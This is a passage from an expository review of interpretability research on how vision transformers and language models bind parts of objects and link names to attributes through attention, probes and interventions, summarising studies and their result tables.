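They tried to separate the two with ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects. For each component, they took the five images with the highest scores and checked whether both directions pointed most strongly to the same object. This was more likely in early layers than in late ones, though the models varied considerably. Attention in later layers therefore seems to connect different objects more often. The researchers chose the examples from the DINO model to illustrate clear cases, so we can't tell from those examples how many of these connections are useful.

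### Position and content

A high cosine doesn't have to mean that patches match by appearance. Pan and colleagues found that some components in early layers respond to position, so two patches could match simply because they are in similar places. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* separates the two by writing each patch's representation as a sum of three parts:

- the average over all patches and images;
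- a position part, which is the average for that place in the image minus the overall average;
- a content part, which is whatever remains.

For example, suppose a coordinate averages 2 overall and 3 in the top left corner. If it is 7 for the top left patch of one photograph, the position part is 3 − 2 = 1 and the content part is 7 − 3 = 4.

Attention scores then split into terms that pair content with content, content with position, position with position, and so on. The researchers compared the squared sizes of these terms over 5,000 photographs in a ViT trained with labels and in DINOv2, a later self-supervised model in the DINO family. In both models, the content-content and content-position terms made up most of the total, particularly in deeper layers. DINOv2 relied more than the label-trained model on the content-position terms, which let a patch attend to a feature in a particular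 part of the image.

To check that they had separated content from position, the researchers trained probes to identify a patch's position from its representation. The probes did almost perfectly on the full representations in early layers, but no better than chance on the content part alone. So attention between patches is not mainly a preference for certain locations.

A large content term does not necessarily mean that attention groups similar patches. Squaring removes the sign, so the term could come from attending to similar content or from avoiding it. The term also includes links between unlike parts, such as an ear and a snout. As in Pan and colleagues' study, the paired directions became less alike with depth. It is less clear how the two models differ here, because the paper describes the labelled model's directions as highly aligned in one place and partly opposed in another.

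### Comparison with human grouping

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that the deeper the layer in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the better the similarity between patches separated an object from its surroundings. One might expect objects to become less distinct in the representations if attention in later layers turns to dissimilar patches.

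They also compared models with people. In their experiment, 72 students saw two dots on a photograph and decided as quickly as possible whether both were on the same object. There were 1,020 combinations of photographs and dots. The students were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots were on the same object. A greater distance between the dots slowed them down when the dots were on the same object, but made little difference when they were on different objects.

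Adeli and colleagues gave a small network the final representations of the two patches under the dots and trained it on about 30,000 other examples. The table shows how often the network answered correctly for each model.

| Model | Design | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | transformer | self-supervised | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 | transformer | self-supervised | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | convolutional | copied from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
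| MAE | transformer | self-supervised | 80.7% |
| DINO | transformer | self-supervised | 76.5% |
| ViT, two versions | transformer | with labels | 70.6% and 72.2% |
| ConvNeXt, two versions | convolutional | with labels | 60.0% and 67.4% |

Across the nine models, those whose patch similarities followed object boundaries more closely also predicted the students' reaction times better (rank correlation 0.95). Adeli and colleagues then retrained the four models that had learned from labels to make their patch similarities resemble DINOv3's. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and the models also predicted reaction times better. The pattern of similarities therefore seems to contribute to human-like grouping.

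None of these results measure attention weights, and a model can represent objects well without attention. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of an image with learned filters and has no attention. In the table, the version that learned from DINOv3 beat every transformer except DINOv2 and DINOv3. However, it learned to represent objects from a model that does use attention.

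The results are also compatible with Pan and colleagues' findings. If patches showing a car's door and tyre attend to each other, or to the same surroundings, their representations can both include information about the car and become more alike. Attention between dissimilar patches could produce similar representations in this way, but neither study tests this.

### Comparing keys with keys

Researchers who want to find objects in an image often compare the keys of two patches instead of comparing one patch's query with the other's key. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) found that key-key and query-query comparisons identified objects about equally well, and better than value-value comparisons. A key-key score applies the same map to both patches, so it is always a similarity measure,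 whatever the head has learned.

If patches already attend to similar patches, replacing the usual scores with key-key scores should change little. Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, made this replacement in the last layer of CLIP without retraining the model. They used CLIP for segmentation, assigning each part of an image to a category by comparing each patch's final representation with those of the category names.

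The next table shows the average score over eight benchmarks. The score is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

| Last layer of CLIP | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.6 |
| Key-key scores | 25.4 |
| Fixed preference for nearby patches | 25.9 |
| Key-key scores and preference for nearby patches | 27.9 |
| Usual attention, other parts of the layer removed | 29.7 |
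| All changes together (NACLIP) | 39.4 |

Using key-key scores nearly doubled the result, so the patches in this layer were probably not attending mainly to patches with similar keys. But the rest of the table suggests other explanations for the gain.

The fixed preference for nearby patches ignores what the image shows, but on average it worked slightly better than comparing keys, which did better on only three of the eight benchmarks. The preference is also very weak, since its formula lets a patch give itself at most e (about 2.7) times the weight it gives the most distant patch. If attention spread this evenly works so well, the original attention must have been harming segmentation, and almost any replacement might have improved the results.

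Hajimiri and colleagues got an even larger improvement by removing the MLP and the skip connection, which carries the previous layer's representation past the attention step. They kept the usual query-key scores, so poor results from the unchanged model don't show that attention alone was the cause.

Grouping similar patches appears to help with segmentation when researchers impose it. MaskCLIP, an earlier method that uses only each patch's own value vector, averages 30.3. SCLIP, in which patches attend to others with similar queries or keys, averages 38.2 without any built-in preference for neighbours. The two methods may also differ in other ways that affect these scores.

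The last layer of CLIP is also an unusual place to study what patches learn to attend to. CLIP's training uses only the output of a summary token, which collects information about the whole image. In the last layer, the queries of the ordinary patches do not affect that output, so the training loss does not depend on where those patches attend.

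## Whether vision models bind patches of the same object

A car's door and tyre may have similar representations because both are parts of cars, or because both are parts of one particular car. The binding claim requires the model to represent which car a patch belongs to and its attention heads to use that information. A model could represent this information without its attention heads using it.

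### A probe for "same object"

For *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, researchers trained probes to decide whether two patches of an ADE20K scene belong to the same object. Let x and y be the representations of the two patches, and let σ be a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers compared these probes:

- linear: σ(w·x + w·y + b)
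- diagonal quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b), where W has nonzero entries only on its diagonal
- full quadratic: σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)
- pointwise: p·q, where p = softmax(Cx + b) and q = softmax(Cy + b)

The linear probe rates each patch separately and adds the ratings, so it can't compare the patches. Its interaction D, which is positive when sharing a value raises the score, is therefore always zero. It can still learn that two patches of sky probably belong together, because sky covers large areas. The diagonal probe compares the patches one coordinate at a time, and the full quadratic probe can compare any combination of coordinates. The pointwise probe assigns each patch to a class, or in another version to an individual object, and then checks whether the assignments agree.

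The full quadratic probe has the same form as an attention score, with W₁x as the query and W₂y as the key. Since "same object" works in both directions, the researchers made the probe symmetric by setting W₂ to W₁ with the signs of some rows reversed. An unchanged row raises the score when the two patches agree, and a reversed row raises it when they differ. The probe can therefore use both similarity and difference, like the matrix that made "cat" attend to "dog" more than to itself.

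The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. The table shows its highest accuracy in each model and the depth of the layer where it occurred, where 1 is the last layer. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
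| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| ViT-Large trained with labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, did slightly worse than the 77.2% that the researchers got from a single threshold on the distance between two patches' embeddings. They conclude that a model acquires binding through particular kinds of training, and that the transformer's design does not guarantee it.

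These accuracies are little evidence of whether the models distinguish objects of the same category. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructed the test and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two different objects of one category, so a probe that got every such pair wrong would lose just one percentage point. The full quadratic probe did beat the pointwise class probe, which suggests that it used more than class, but the class probe had to rely on its own guesses about each patch's class. The street with two identical cars is a better test of whether a model distinguishes objects of the same category.

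### Three red cars and a boat

The researchers built a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the trained quadratic probe to each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, including parts of the cars and the boat's hull. In middle layers, it increasingly linked each patch to others from the same object. In later layers, it linked patches from all the cars, grouping them by class instead of by individual object.

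A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, showed the same change. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch from each car mostly scored close to 0, as they should. By the last layer, many scored close to 1.

The model can separate identical cars only by using position. If two patches have the same pixels and the model adds no information about where they are, they enter the first layer as the same vector. They therefore have the same query and attention weights and receive the same output, in that layer and every later one. The researchers found that a probe for a patch's coordinates became much less accurate around layer 21 of 24. They suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and later discards it in favour of meaning.

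The probe's scores may have changed for another reason. The researchers trained a new probe for each layer, on pairs that rarely required it to separate two objects of the same class. If class becomes easier to read in later layers, the probes there will use it even if those layers still distinguish individual objects.

In another test, the researchers compared corresponding patches of four identical cars. They subtracted the representations of the first car's patches from those of the second, third and fourth. The differences formed three clusters along just three directions, one for each of the other cars. Patches of the same car thus share roughly the same shift, like the mark meaning "left car" imagined earlier. But the cars differed only in position, so the shift could represent a place in the image as easily as an object.

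### How the signal fades with distance

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* uses the same kind of probe to study how the signal depends on distance. Among pairs from one object, the probability that the probe assigns to "same object" falls as the distance d between the patches grows, and then levels off. The fitted formula is

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how quickly it fades, and c is the floor. For DINOv3 on COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The part above the floor therefore shrinks by 63% for every 5.5 patches. The average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ at about 7.6 and c at 0.42.

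This decline explains why the probe does worse on large objects, which have more patches that are far apart. It recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. At the same distance between patches, objects of different sizes gave nearly the same results.

Some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar representations. The paper emphasises the floor more, interpreting it as a weaker signal that tracks class at any distance. The floor's height alone can't show this. The probe's training data had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so with no information it would give every pair a probability of about 0.5. A value of 0.43 for distant patches of the same object is meaningful only when compared with the value for distant patches of different objects, which the formula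 doesn't cover.

Pairs of patches from different objects, which the probe should reject, provide better evidence. The probe wrongly linked these patches more often when the objects belonged to the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. The signal evidently reflects both the individual object and its class, because a probe that responded only to individuals would show no such gap, and one that responded only to class would link patches from two cars as often as patches from the same car.

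A street scene might contain one long bus and, elsewhere, two short buses parked end to end. The part of the signal that fades with distance links neighbouring patches but barely connects the front of the long bus to its rear. The class part can connect them, but it also connects the front of one short bus to the rear of the other. The probe therefore has little basis for telling whether two distant patches belong to the same bus.

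A classifier based on plain cosine similarity had a smaller same-class gap, 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The paper concludes that similarity between representations does not fully explain the probe's use of class. That is plausible, but a classifier that separates objects poorly in general also tends to have a small gap, so the difference in gaps may partly reflect the probe's greater accuracy.

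### How much binding information the patches hold

To measure the binding information I(O; Z) in a trained model, Huang and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes. For each image they chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random locations. Identifying which of the 64 possible objects are present takes 39.9 bits. Identifying only the colours and shapes takes 7.0 of these, so the remaining 32.9 bits concern which colour goes with which shape.

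To estimate how much of this DINOv2-Large represents, they trained probes to predict whether each possible object was present. The probes' total loss is at least the uncertainty that remains given the representation, so subtracting the loss from 39.9 bits gives a conservative estimate of I(O; Z). They compared the estimates for the patches and the summary token.

| Representation | Binding information | Share of the total | Share beyond the features |
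|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token loses more than half of the binding information, and the rest is hard to extract. A linear probe recovered only 0.3 bits beyond the features, while a quadratic probe recovered 12.5. The patches retain nearly all of the binding information, so a model can encode which colour belongs to which shape even when that information is missing from its summary of the image.

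The probe for the patches was a simple attention head. For each possible object, such as a red square, it learned a query, compared that query with every patch and averaged the patches, weighting each by its similarity to the query. When the object was present, the patch with the highest weight was almost always on it. This shows that attention can retrieve a bound object. But the researchers trained this head themselves, and they caution that a probe can decode information the model may never use.

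The test also concerns a different kind of binding from the link between a door and a tyre. Each object is a single shape in one place, so the same patches show both its colour and its shape, and the model may not need to link distant patches to keep the two together.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no layer can add binding information that was missing from the layer before it. The image contains all the information about which patches belong together, so when a probe succeeds in the middle layers but not in earlier ones, the model has made this information easier to read.

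### Shuffling and injecting the signal

The study that introduced the original probe tested whether DINOv2-Large uses the same-object signal by changing that signal at layer 18. The researchers treated each patch's representation as the sum of two parts, one describing the patch's features and one indicating its object, and used the quadratic probe to extract the object part. They then either shuffled the object parts among the patches of an image or replaced each one with the average over the patch's true object. After each change, they retrained a simple segmentation model on the result.

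| Change at layer 18 | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by individual object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 |

The scores are percentages of overlap between the predicted and true regions. Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by about 7 points and the score for classes by about 5. It also raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, so the shuffled part contains information useful for the model's training task. That information may not be about which patches belong to the same object, because the probe also responds to class. The experiment also did not compare the damage with the effect of shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the representation.

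Even though the researchers computed the true averages from the correct outlines, injecting them raised the score for individual objects by only 1.9 points. Complete replacement slightly lowered the score for classes. The paper states that it does not establish a causal link between object binding and performance on such tasks.

### Does attention follow the signal?

If attention uses the signal, a patch should attend more to patches that the probe assigns to the same object. On the image with two cars and a boat, the researchers compared the probe's same-object scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. In the middle layers, the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention weights.

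The researchers expected a modest figure because attention has many roles besides binding. In later layers, for example, some patches attended strongly to background patches, which the model may be using for internal processing. The numbers fit equally well with the interpretation that attention mostly tracks something other than binding, so they don't establish either explanation.

The correlation between attention and the same-object score can be low even when attention strongly favors patches of the same object. Suppose a quarter of all pairs come from the same object, and each patch divides its attention equally among a tenth of the patches on its own object. All attention stays within the object, yet the correlation is only 0.28, because attention goes to a few patches while the same-object score is high for many.

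The correlation can also make binding look more important than it is. Patches that are close together or look alike tend to belong to the same object, so a head that attended to nearby patches regardless of which object they belonged to would still show a positive correlation. The researchers did not correct for distance or appearance.

They also tried using the next layer's query and key maps as a probe, training only the constant b, but this did worse than the full quadratic probe. However, the printed formula has a minus sign before the attention score, so a higher score would make "same object" less likely. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the comparison gives little evidence about whether the maps pick out objects.

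### Heads that read from the same place

*Objects as Addresses* examines individual heads and controls for category and distance. Each test compares two patches from one object with two patches from different objects of the same category in the same photograph, separated by the same distance in the same direction. The researchers chose the best head in each model on one set of photographs and tested it on another. The next table shows, for seven of the eight models, how often a same-object pair scored higher than a different-object pair, where 0.5 is chance.

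| Model | Attention weights | Similarity of values | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.627 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| DINOv2 | 0.795 | 0.636 | 0.563 |
| DINOv3 | 0.810 | 0.596 | 0.605 |
| MAE | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.621 |
| CLIP | 0.779 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
| SigLIP (images and text) | 0.737 | 0.581 | 0.550 |
| ViT trained with labels | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.596 |

Some attention heads clearly separate individual objects, and they do so better than the overall similarity of the representations does. In most of the models, only a few heads do this well. This is consistent with a weak correlation between attention and the same-object score, because most attention does not track individual objects.

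Patches of one object also tended to attend to the same region of the image, whether or not they attended to each other. A pairwise correlation would miss this shared pattern. In DINOv2, comparing two patches' full attention patterns gave a score of 0.873, against 0.795 for the attention between them. The researchers call the average location of a patch's attention its "address".

Addresses depend very little on appearance. The researchers compared different body parts, such as a head and a torso, in photographs of several people. Using the addresses, they could tell whether the parts belonged to one person with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.720 for the values and 0.651 for the representations. In the opposite test, they pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene. Each copy had its own address, and when one copy moved, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average while the other's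 moved by 1.0.

The mechanism is matching by location. In the DINOv2 head that the researchers studied most closely, part of each key encodes the patch's row r and column c. This part gives a location the score

αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc,

where the five coefficients come from the attending patch's query. The squared terms allow the score to peak anywhere in the image, so a query can in effect ask for a particular region. The rest of the score depends on what the image shows there.

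To test this, the researchers replaced the five coefficients of a patch on person A with those of a patch on person B. The edited patch's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Changes of the same size that left the coefficients alone had almost no effect. Two later heads still attended more to person A, so the edit controlled where one head attended but did not reassign the patch to person B throughout the network.

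These heads support the binding claim, but not as people usually state it. The door and the tyre of the left-hand car each have a query that matches the keys in roughly the same place, so the two patches need not look alike or attend to each other. The tyre's query must already contain information about where its car is, and the experiment doesn't explain how that information got into the query.

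In DINOv2-Base and DINOv3-Base, heads in layer 10 of 12 distinguished identical zebras, at a depth where the earlier probe on DINOv2-Large tended to merge the three identical red cars. The models differ in size, but both results could hold if a small part of the representation preserves the individual while the rest increasingly encodes the class.

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, also found that a head's location is a poor guide to its function. In DINO, many heads in layers 8 to 10 highlighted objects, while four of the twelve heads in the last layer often did not. But their test separated objects from the background, so it doesn't show which of these heads distinguish one object from another.

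### How attention may help to build the signal

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested whether continuous outlines help a model work out which patches belong together. They trained same-object probes on images of two identical blobs close together. They then rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob, which broke up the outlines but kept the colours and textures. The best probe accuracy for DINOv2 was 98.7% on intact blobs and 87.2% on scrambled ones. Continuous outlines therefore help, but the probes still did far better than chance without them.

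MAE did just as well, with 99.0% on intact blobs, and one of its heads had the highest attention score in the comparison of individuals. Yet the original probe barely beat the baseline for MAE, and the distance study measured its signal at only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. These low figures come from probes of MAE's representations of ordinary scenes, where the information may be hard to read, so they don't show that MAE can't bind.

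Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for heads that follow outlines. They measured how strongly neighbouring patches attended to a patch on a blob's edge, then rotated that patch and measured again. The rotation kept the same pixels but broke the outline. Heads that responded much more strongly to the continuous outline were mostly in the first four layers, and they tended to be the same heads for blobs, open curves and photographed objects. These heads respond to whether two edges fit together, which is again different from similarity.

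When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages, the probes usually lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This effect was often more specific than the effect of disabling random heads, at least in one layer of each model. Tartaglini and Lepori call the result preliminary, partly because many models have more than five such heads. The result suggests that attention in early layers helps create the same-object signal. Comparing the signal with attention in the next layer could not reveal this role.

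## How language models bind names to attributes

A language model often has to link two words that only the current text connects. Suppose a prompt reads, "The hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" The words "jam" and "Z" have no category in common, and nothing the model learned about jam in training can help, because another prompt could put the jam in box O. Attention by category would not distinguish the boxes either, since O and Z are both box labels. The model has to link "jam" to "Z" as it reads, much as a vision transformer has to mark which patches belong to which of two identical cars.

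### An index for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same index, which they call a binding ID. The hat and box O get index 0, and the jam and box Z get index 1. The model adds a vector for the index to the representation of each word:

representation of "jam" = f(jam) + b(1)

representation of "Z" = g(Z) + c(1)

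Here f and g give the word's own content, and b and c give the index vectors for names and attributes. To answer the question, the model finds the index of "jam" and then the box label with the same index. Since b(1) and c(1) may be quite different vectors, "jam" and "Z" can share an index without being any more similar.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B, mostly with prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. They first took the representation of a country from one prompt and put it in the same place in another. In the box example, this is like replacing "Z" with "Q" from a prompt whose second sentence puts a pen in box Q. The model then answered as if the jam were in box Q. The representation of "Q" seems to contain the label and its index, but nothing that ties it to the pen.

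They then changed only the index. Subtracting the average representation of many first attributes from that of many second attributes cancels the contributions of individual words and leaves c(1) − c(0). Adding this difference to "O" and subtracting it from "Z" swaps their indices, so the model should now answer that the jam is in box O. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

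| Change | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the attributes' indices | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' indices | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Either swap alone reverses the answers, but making both swaps, as in the fourth row, restores them. The answer therefore depends on whether the name's index matches the attribute's.

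The index doesn't depend much on what it labels. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the indices with ones estimated from either the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 88% with indices from the same task, 80% with indices from sentences about who likes which fruit, and 71% with indices from sentences about coloured shapes. Without any indices it was 30%, about chance. Indices from prompts that listed all the names before all the countries gave 87%, so the two members of a pair don't have to be in the same clause.

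Later work traces the index to the order of the pairs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it a common finding that models encode the order of the names, whatever the names are, and align it with the order of the attributes. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), changing a name's representation along the few directions that encode order makes the model link the name to a different attribute.

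This is compatible with another result from Feng and Steinhardt. When they made the model treat the two names as if they had traded places in the text, its answers hardly changed, but they did this after the model had computed the representations. If the model records "second" in the representation of "jam" when it first processes the sentence, moving that representation later doesn't erase the record.

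Language models don't use an index for some tasks. Feng and Steinhardt found that in a multiple-choice task with the answer options before the question, Tulu 13B stored each option's letter directly in the representation of the option's text.

### Three ways to find the box

With two pairs, an index only has to distinguish first from second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups of two or three words, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three mechanisms:

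- **Positional:** the model works out that "jam" is in the second group and retrieves the box from the second group.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the box that it stored together with the word "jam".
- **Reflexive:** the model has already obtained a pointer to the answer "Z" and uses it to find "Z" in the text.

A decoder needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Suppose a text mentions "jam" before the label of its box, "Z", and then asks "What is in box Z?" The representation of "jam" can't include a label that comes later, so the model stores a pointer to "jam" in the representation of "Z". When "Z" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer from the first "Z" and uses it to find "jam".

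The three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the representation of the last token from one prompt and inserted it into another. For example, the first prompt might list jam–O, hat–Q, pen–Z and cup–R, in that order, and ask about the hat, while the second lists hat–O, jam–Z, pen–Q and cup–R. The model should then answer Z if the inserted representation carries "second group", O if it carries "hat", and Q if it carries a pointer to Q.

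In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, suggesting that the mechanism located the group only approximately. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and their influence depended on where the answer appeared within its group. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last word, as in the question about the jam, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first word. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle.

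Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l)·[i = l] + w_ref(r)·[i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve centred on p, and it is widest when p is in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms affects only one group. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma's answers and compared the formula's predictions with the model's actual probabilities on new combinations of p, l and r. In this comparison, a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

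| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as an exact index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
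| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between their full formula, which scores about 0.95, and the earlier view that models use an exact index, which scores 0.44. But much of this gap comes from requiring the index to be exact. A purely positional mechanism scores considerably higher if it is allowed to be imprecise.

The results are compatible with those of Feng and Steinhardt, because in a list of two pairs each pair is either first or last. When filler sentences between the groups lengthened the prompt to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

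### What the heads compare

These experiments changed whole representations. Lee and colleagues instead examined the scores of individual attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using contrastive covariance, the method they had used to isolate categories in queries and keys. They wrote 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each and selected the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They took the queries from the last token of the prompt and the keys from the box labels.

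They isolated order by comparing the key of the box in the same place as the requested item with the keys of the other boxes. They isolated word identity by comparing the key of a box that held the jam with the key of the same box in a copy of the prompt that replaced the jam with a pen. The box's label and position were the same in both prompts, so any difference had to come from the word.

Order usually took up two or three directions in a head, and word identity nine or ten. These numbers levelled off as Lee and colleagues included more items, so the heads don't use a separate direction for each place or word. In each set of directions, the main axis separated all queries from all keys, but queries and keys with the same order or word lined up along other axes. The key of "Z" therefore contains information about "jam", just as the representation of "Sue" in an earlier example contained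 the information that "Mary" came before it.

In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order part or the word part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

Lee and colleagues split each query into an order part, a word part and a remainder, which splits the attention score in the same way. They show the result for only one prompt and give no overall figure. In that prompt, a visible part of the score came from the remainder, so the heads also respond to something besides order and word. The word part contributed more than the order part, possibly just because it has more directions, and each of the two favoured a different wrong box.

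Since Lee and colleagues changed only keys, their interventions can't show that the heads also use the index in the query. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) changed both. They described three objects in three boxes, told the model to swap the contents of two boxes, and asked what one of them contained. In heads that help select the object, they estimated the average query and key for each index and used the differences to change one index into another. If the heads match indices, changing only the query or only the keys should move attention to another pair, while changing both should leave it where it was.

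The table shows how far attention moved toward the other pair, measured as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

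Gemma 2 9B behaved as predicted. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, but the effects were small. In the Llama models, changing the query did not move attention in the predicted direction any more than a random change did, and changing the query and keys together did not cancel the effect of changing the keys.

This is puzzling because Lee and colleagues found that queries and keys line up by order in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different tasks and probably different heads. Oh and Demberg note that their averages could miss an index that a model encodes in a more complicated way. So for Llama, the evidence that heads match indices comes from how queries and keys line up and from changing the keys. There is no direct evidence yet from changing the query.

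### Is a shared index a shared concept?

The query at the end of the prompt and the key of "Z" match on a latent value, as the weaker form of the grouping claim predicts. This value is either "second" or "jam", and neither is a concept that the tokens share in the way that "cat" and "dog" share "animal". The index "second" is arbitrary, because a pen that came second in another prompt would have the same index as the jam, and indices from sentences about fruit also work in sentences about capitals. The word "jam" is more specific than a category. If the hat were a loaf of bread, a head that matched on the category "food" could not distinguish the jam's box from the bread's.

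One could count "belongs to the second pair" as a property that "jam" and "Z" share, just as two patches can share the property of belonging to the left-hand car. The evidence would then support a version of the binding claim. However, the heads that Lee and colleagues measured attend from the last token of the prompt to "Z", not from "Z" to "jam". "Z" must have received the information about "jam" from an earlier token, but these experiments don't show whether similarity was involved in that step. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that some attention heads compare binding IDs.

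The swap task suggests that the index works more like an address. Oh and Demberg found that after an instruction to swap the contents of boxes R and S, the model mostly leaves the original pairs as they are instead of updating both boxes immediately. When it reaches a question about box R, it looks for the object with the index of box S, so the object's own representation doesn't have to change.

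One step in the reflexive mechanism seems to rely on likeness. For questions such as "What is in box Z?", Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the "Z" in the question from attending to the earlier "Z" and the token right after it. Accuracy in Gemma 2 2B fell to 6%. For a question that relies on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when they kept the question word from attending to any of the words in the list. In the reflexive case, a word therefore has to retrieve information from its own earlier copy, whereas in the GPT-2 head that groups animals, the one word "cat" avoids is its own earlier copy. The reflexive link connects two occurrences of the same word rather than members of a category.

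Binding by index doesn't require attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". One network was a transformer, and another was an MLP with no attention, which received the whole sequence as one long vector. In both, changing the index inside the network switched the answer to the other attribute in 100% of tests.

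The training data mattered more than the design. In the transformer, this intervention's success rate fell to 44% when every word appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute, and to 23% when there were only five different words. Li and Webb don't know how the MLP implements the index, so the MLP's index may work differently from the transformer's.

Li and Webb also trained a transformer whose heads used the same map for queries, keys and values, which makes every score a true inner product. It learned to represent abstract roles as reliably as an ordinary transformer, but they tested it on continuing patterns such as ABA and ABB, not on linking names to attributes.

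### Roles and fillers

Dhayalkar describes attention as retrieving the filler for a role, which is another way to read these results. In the box example, "jam" is the role and "Z" is the filler, and the key of the token "Z" records that it belongs with "jam".

The account borrows from vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for storing structured information in long vectors. In one version, every word is a random list of 1s and −1s, and multiplying two lists entry by entry binds them. A single vector can then store both pairs:

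s = hat × O + jam × Z

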